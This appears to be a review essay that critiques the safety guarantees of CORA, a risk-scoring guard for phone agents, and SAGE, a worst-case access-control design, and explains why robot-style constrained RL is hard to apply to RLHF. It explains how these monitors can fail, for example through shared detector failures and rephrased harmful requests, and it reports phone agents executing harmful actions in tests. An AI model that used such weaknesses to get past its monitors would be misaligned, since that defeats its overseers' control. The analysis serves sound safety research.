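An agent that operates a phone can send money or share private files, so *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) checks each tap, swipe or text entry before it happens. A network called the Guardian gives the proposed action a risk score $s$ between 0 and 1. If the score is at most a threshold $\tau$, the phone executes the action. Otherwise a second model, the Diagnostician, decides whether to abort, ask the user or have the agent reconsider.

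Conformal risk control sets the threshold from $n$ labelled steps that played no part in training. With $\ell_i = 1$ for a harmful step and 0 otherwise, CORA picks the highest $\tau$ for which

$$\frac{1}{n+1}\Bigl(1 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i\,\mathbf{1}\{s_i \le \tau\}\Bigr) \le d .$$

With 1,075 steps and a budget of 5%, at most 52 harmful steps may score below the threshold.

The proof assumes that the $n$ calibration steps and the next step are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Suppose the threshold were chosen with the next step's label also known, so that at most a share $d$ of all $n+1$ steps were both harmful and executed. By symmetry, the next step would be one of these with probability at most $d$. CORA's formula adds 1 to count the next step as harmful before its label is known, so CORA's threshold is never higher than the one chosen with the label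 known and cannot let more harm through.

The guarantee still holds only in expectation. A 5% budget allows an average of one harmful step in a 20-step task, and an accidental tap counts as much as emptying a bank account. The limit also applies to all proposed steps, including blocked ones, so a 1% budget does not guarantee that at most 1% of autonomous actions are harmful, although Feng and colleagues write that it does. If the Guardian blocked 90% of steps, 10% of the executed ones could be harmful.

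In the main calibration test, CORA set a threshold of 0.952, executed 89.95% of steps and allowed harm in 2.42% of all steps. The paper describes these 1,075 steps as both the calibration pool and the holdout set, so the figure may not be an independent check. In another test at the same threshold, which compared versions of the Diagnostician, harm reached 5.67% and exceeded the budget. CORA also executed more steps in that test (93.30%), presumably because the Diagnostician let some rejected actions through. The proof covers only the Guardian's threshold.

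Feng and colleagues also wrote 150 harmful phone tasks. On these, CORA executed harmful actions in 4.37% of steps. AutoGLM, the agent CORA was protecting, did so in 3.58% of steps when it ran without the check. Both rates are under the 5% budget, so meeting it here is little evidence that the check works. CORA's "goal achievement rate" was much higher, at 79.8% against 44.4%, but the paper defines this as the share of steps executed, not of tasks completed. On 20 harmless tasks, CORA completed eight and AutoGLM six.

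Some of the results contradict their definitions. For GPT-5, the reported harm rate among executed steps (0.34%) is lower than the rate among all steps (0.40%), which is impossible.

### SAGE: the worst posterior

In *SAGE*, a design for controlling access to powerful models, "worst case" means the least favourable of several probability distributions over how dangerous a request is. Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, starts from an estimated posterior $\hat p$ and lets any other distribution replace a share $\varepsilon$ of it. The highest expected loss from a response $g$ is then

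$$K(g) = (1-\varepsilon) \sum_z \hat p(z)\, C(g,z) + \varepsilon \max_z C(g,z) ,$$

where $z$ is the true level of danger and $C$ the loss. With an estimated loss of 0.02, a maximum of 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the result is 0.118. SAGE permits only responses below a fixed ceiling and considers usefulness second. If the ceiling is below $\varepsilon$, it forbids every response that could cause the maximum loss, however unlikely that is.

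SAGE's experiment does not test this rule. It sent 84 cases to each of ten commercial models and obtained 794 responses, of which automated judges successfully scored 375. The models rarely complied with harmful requests and differed mainly in how well they handled harmless ones. Eslamimehr used formal model checking, but only on simplified abstractions of parts of the design.

One of SAGE's theorems applies to combining safety checks. If three detectors each miss 5% of catastrophic requests and their errors are independent, all three will miss the same request 0.0125% of the time. If there is also a 1% chance of a shared failure that disables all three, the bound on that rate rises to 1.01%, and adding detectors cannot bring it below 1%.

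### Why the transfer is hard

In a robot simulator, the cost of a collision is part of the program, but another learned model has to estimate the cost of a language model's response. Safe RLHF's cost model, trained on data from all three rounds, classified 85.83% of responses correctly. If it erred equally often on harmful and harmless responses, and 1% of responses were harmful, it would flag about nine harmful responses and 140 harmless ones in every 1,000. A tail constraint would then mostly penalize responses that the cost model had misclassified.

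Severity is even harder to learn. Comparisons show which of two responses is worse, but once annotators nearly always agree, the data contain almost no information about how much worse it is. But CVaR averages the scores learned from these comparisons as if they measured damage. HC-RLHF also drops the two terms of the cost model's loss that fix the zero point. Adding the same constant to every cost then leaves the training loss unchanged, so a limit of zero has no fixed meaning.

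Many of the methods for robots, such as Gaussian processes and TCRL, also rely on a distance between states. Prompts have no such simple measure, because similar wording doesn't mean similar risk. "How do I kill a process?" and "How do I kill a person?" differ by one word, but only the second is about harming someone. A request for a dangerous recipe also stays dangerous when it is completely reworded or translated. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that HC-RLHF's guarantee can weaken if users rephrase harmful requests or send them more often than in training.

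The most severe harms are also too rare to estimate from ordinary samples. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one response in 100,000 is catastrophic, evaluators would have to judge about 300,000 responses correctly and find no catastrophic ones. A service that answers 100 million prompts a day could meet that standard and still produce up to 1,000 catastrophic responses daily.
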